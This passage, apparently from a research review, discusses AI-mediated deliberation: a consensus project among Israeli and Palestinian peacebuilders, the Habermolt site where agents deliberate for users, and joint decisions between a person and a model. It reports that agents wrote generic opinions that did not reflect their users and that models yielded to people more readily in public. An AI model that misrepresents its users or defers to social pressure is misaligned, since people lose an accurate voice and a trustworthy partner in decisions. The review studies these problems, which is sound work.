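An answer's rank depends on its lowest support in any of the three groups. If support is 95%, 90% and 60% for one answer and 80%, 78% and 75% for another, the second ranks higher despite its lower average. A side therefore can't win by bringing more people. Language models from the GPT-4 series condensed the best answers into short statements, and people from all sides reviewed the wording. Every participant then voted on the results, and no AI took part in this final vote.

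Agreement here meant that a large majority of each group voted "agree" or "strongly agree". At least 84% of each group supported each of the ten published statements, and at least 90% supported each of the five addressed to world leaders. Participants ranked "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first.

The final vote shows that people endorsed the statements as written, which a model's summary could not show, but not that anyone changed their mind. Many participants may have wanted a ceasefire and the release of the hostages from the start. All the participants were peacebuilders, so they don't represent Israelis or Palestinians in general. Konya and colleagues acknowledge this and present the project as a case study without a controlled comparison. Before it began, many people involved doubted that the groups would find any meaningful common ground.

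The clearest case of conversation improving an agreement came from a small meeting between two dialogues. Israeli participants had said that they would not accept any justification of the attack of October 7th, and others worried that this would rule out discussing why it had happened. As they talked, they separated a justification, which claims that the attack was morally right, from an explanation, which only says what caused it. Ranking existing answers could not have produced this distinction, and people went on to use it when they discussed other difficult subjects.

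### Sending an agent instead

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back to the discussion. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026, *HABERMOLT*) launched Habermolt, a public website where AI agents do this for people, to see what happens when people delegate deliberation. Each agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a memory. It can then join discussions by itself, write an opinion in the user's name, propose a statement for the group and rank the statements that all the agents have proposed.

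The Schulze method combines the rankings, and the statement in first place counts as the consensus. No minimum share of users has to support it, and it may change whenever an agent joins or a user edits something. When an agent proposes a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every other agent's ranking until that agent ranks it. Until all the agents have done so, the result depends partly on preferences that no agent or person has expressed.

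When Low and colleagues wrote, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is". This suggests that the agents were partly writing what the model would write about the topic for any user. However, the comparison includes only 33 opinions that followed an interview, and similarity is an indirect measure of whether an opinion faithfully represents the user's view.

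The site's winning statements seemed to represent the agents well. Low and colleagues compared them with summaries that a single model had written from all the opinions. Two language models judged which statement better fitted each agent's stored profile and opinion. The site's statement won 62% of the clear verdicts from one judge and 93% from the other. But the users did not rate the statements.

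The statements were also vague. The judges rated them 2.2 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (drafted policy), while statements from a model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. A statement that specifies a deadline or who must pay gives somebody a reason to object.

Users can correct what their agents have said, and a weekly email invites them to do so. Only 8 of the 91 users whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked. Quaker clerks learn not to take silence for consent, and these users weren't even present for the discussion. So we don't know whether the users endorse the statements their agents agreed on.

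### When a person and a model have to agree

A model can also be one of the parties, as when a doctor and a diagnostic model disagree about a patient, or a manager and an agent about a budget. The protocol of Collina and colleagues requires both sides to stay calibrated. If they don't, one may simply defer to the other.

There is evidence that people can yield to models and that models can yield to people. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which dialogues with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Most of the models in Bito and colleagues' banana-or-apple experiment gave way to people more readily in public. But neither experiment required a person and a model to reach a joint decision, so we can't tell from them which would yield if they had to.

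Ma and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to a joint decision. As Zaghouani describes their work, a language model served as a bridge between a person and an AI system, and both could update their decisions over several exchanges. People performed better with this structured disagreement than with conventional explanations of the AI's advice. Better performance doesn't show whether people believed the result when the conversation was over.

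Counting how often each side gives way isn't enough either, because the same counts can go with very different accuracy. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 patients, and the doctor is right on 50 and the model on the other 50. If the doctor gives way in 35 of the cases where the model is right and 15 of those where it is wrong, the pair reaches the right answer 70 times. If the doctor gives way in 15 of the cases where the model is right and 35 of those where it is wrong, the pair is right only 30 times. In both versions, the doctor and the model each give way 50 times.

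A useful experiment would therefore collect private answers from the person and the model before and after the conversation, then ask the person again about a week later, without the model. A doctor who agrees at the time but returns to the first diagnosis a week later probably either conceded without being convinced or was convinced only briefly. The reruns described earlier can show whether the model changed its answer because of the doctor's reasons or just the doctor's insistence.

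Asking people whether they feel they reached agreement would be a poor test of whether they did. Koudenburg, Kutlaca and Kuppens argue in *The experience and emergence of attitudinal consensus in conversations* that this feeling depends on the form of a conversation as well as its content, because people judge from the form whether they are on the same wavelength. They studied conversations between people. If the same holds with a model, one that replies smoothly could leave a person feeling that they agree when they don't.

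### Who is willing to take part

All of these studies depend on people who chose to join. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, reports a survey of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to take part in deliberation if an AI would facilitate it. People already sceptical of AI were the most reluctant. Respondents did not see what such a system would produce, so some might change their minds after trying one.

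People who take part in discussions mediated by AI tend to like them. In surveys after the sessions with the Habermas Machine, participants usually said they had influenced the outcome and almost never said they had felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Tessler and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which people rated discussions with an automated moderator on a deliberative polling platform about as highly as those with human moderators. These ratings come from people who had agreed to take part, and the German survey suggests that they differ from those who would refuse.

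If sceptics stay away from a citizens' assembly because an AI runs it, the assembly may find it easier to agree, but its statement will represent the views of fewer people. An organiser could offer a human mediator as an alternative and compare the conclusions of the two kinds of group.

Language keeps other people from taking part. Sharoff describes a project in which researchers judged that 92% to 96% of the sentences in a set of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying for readers such as migrants, elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities. A model can rewrite an invitation or a briefing for them, and help them explain their own views. But the Habermas Machine's reward model predicts each person's preferences from a paragraph of text, and Tessler and colleagues warn that these predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard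 English. One remedy they suggest is to show participants the predicted rankings and let them correct mistakes before the machine chooses a statement.
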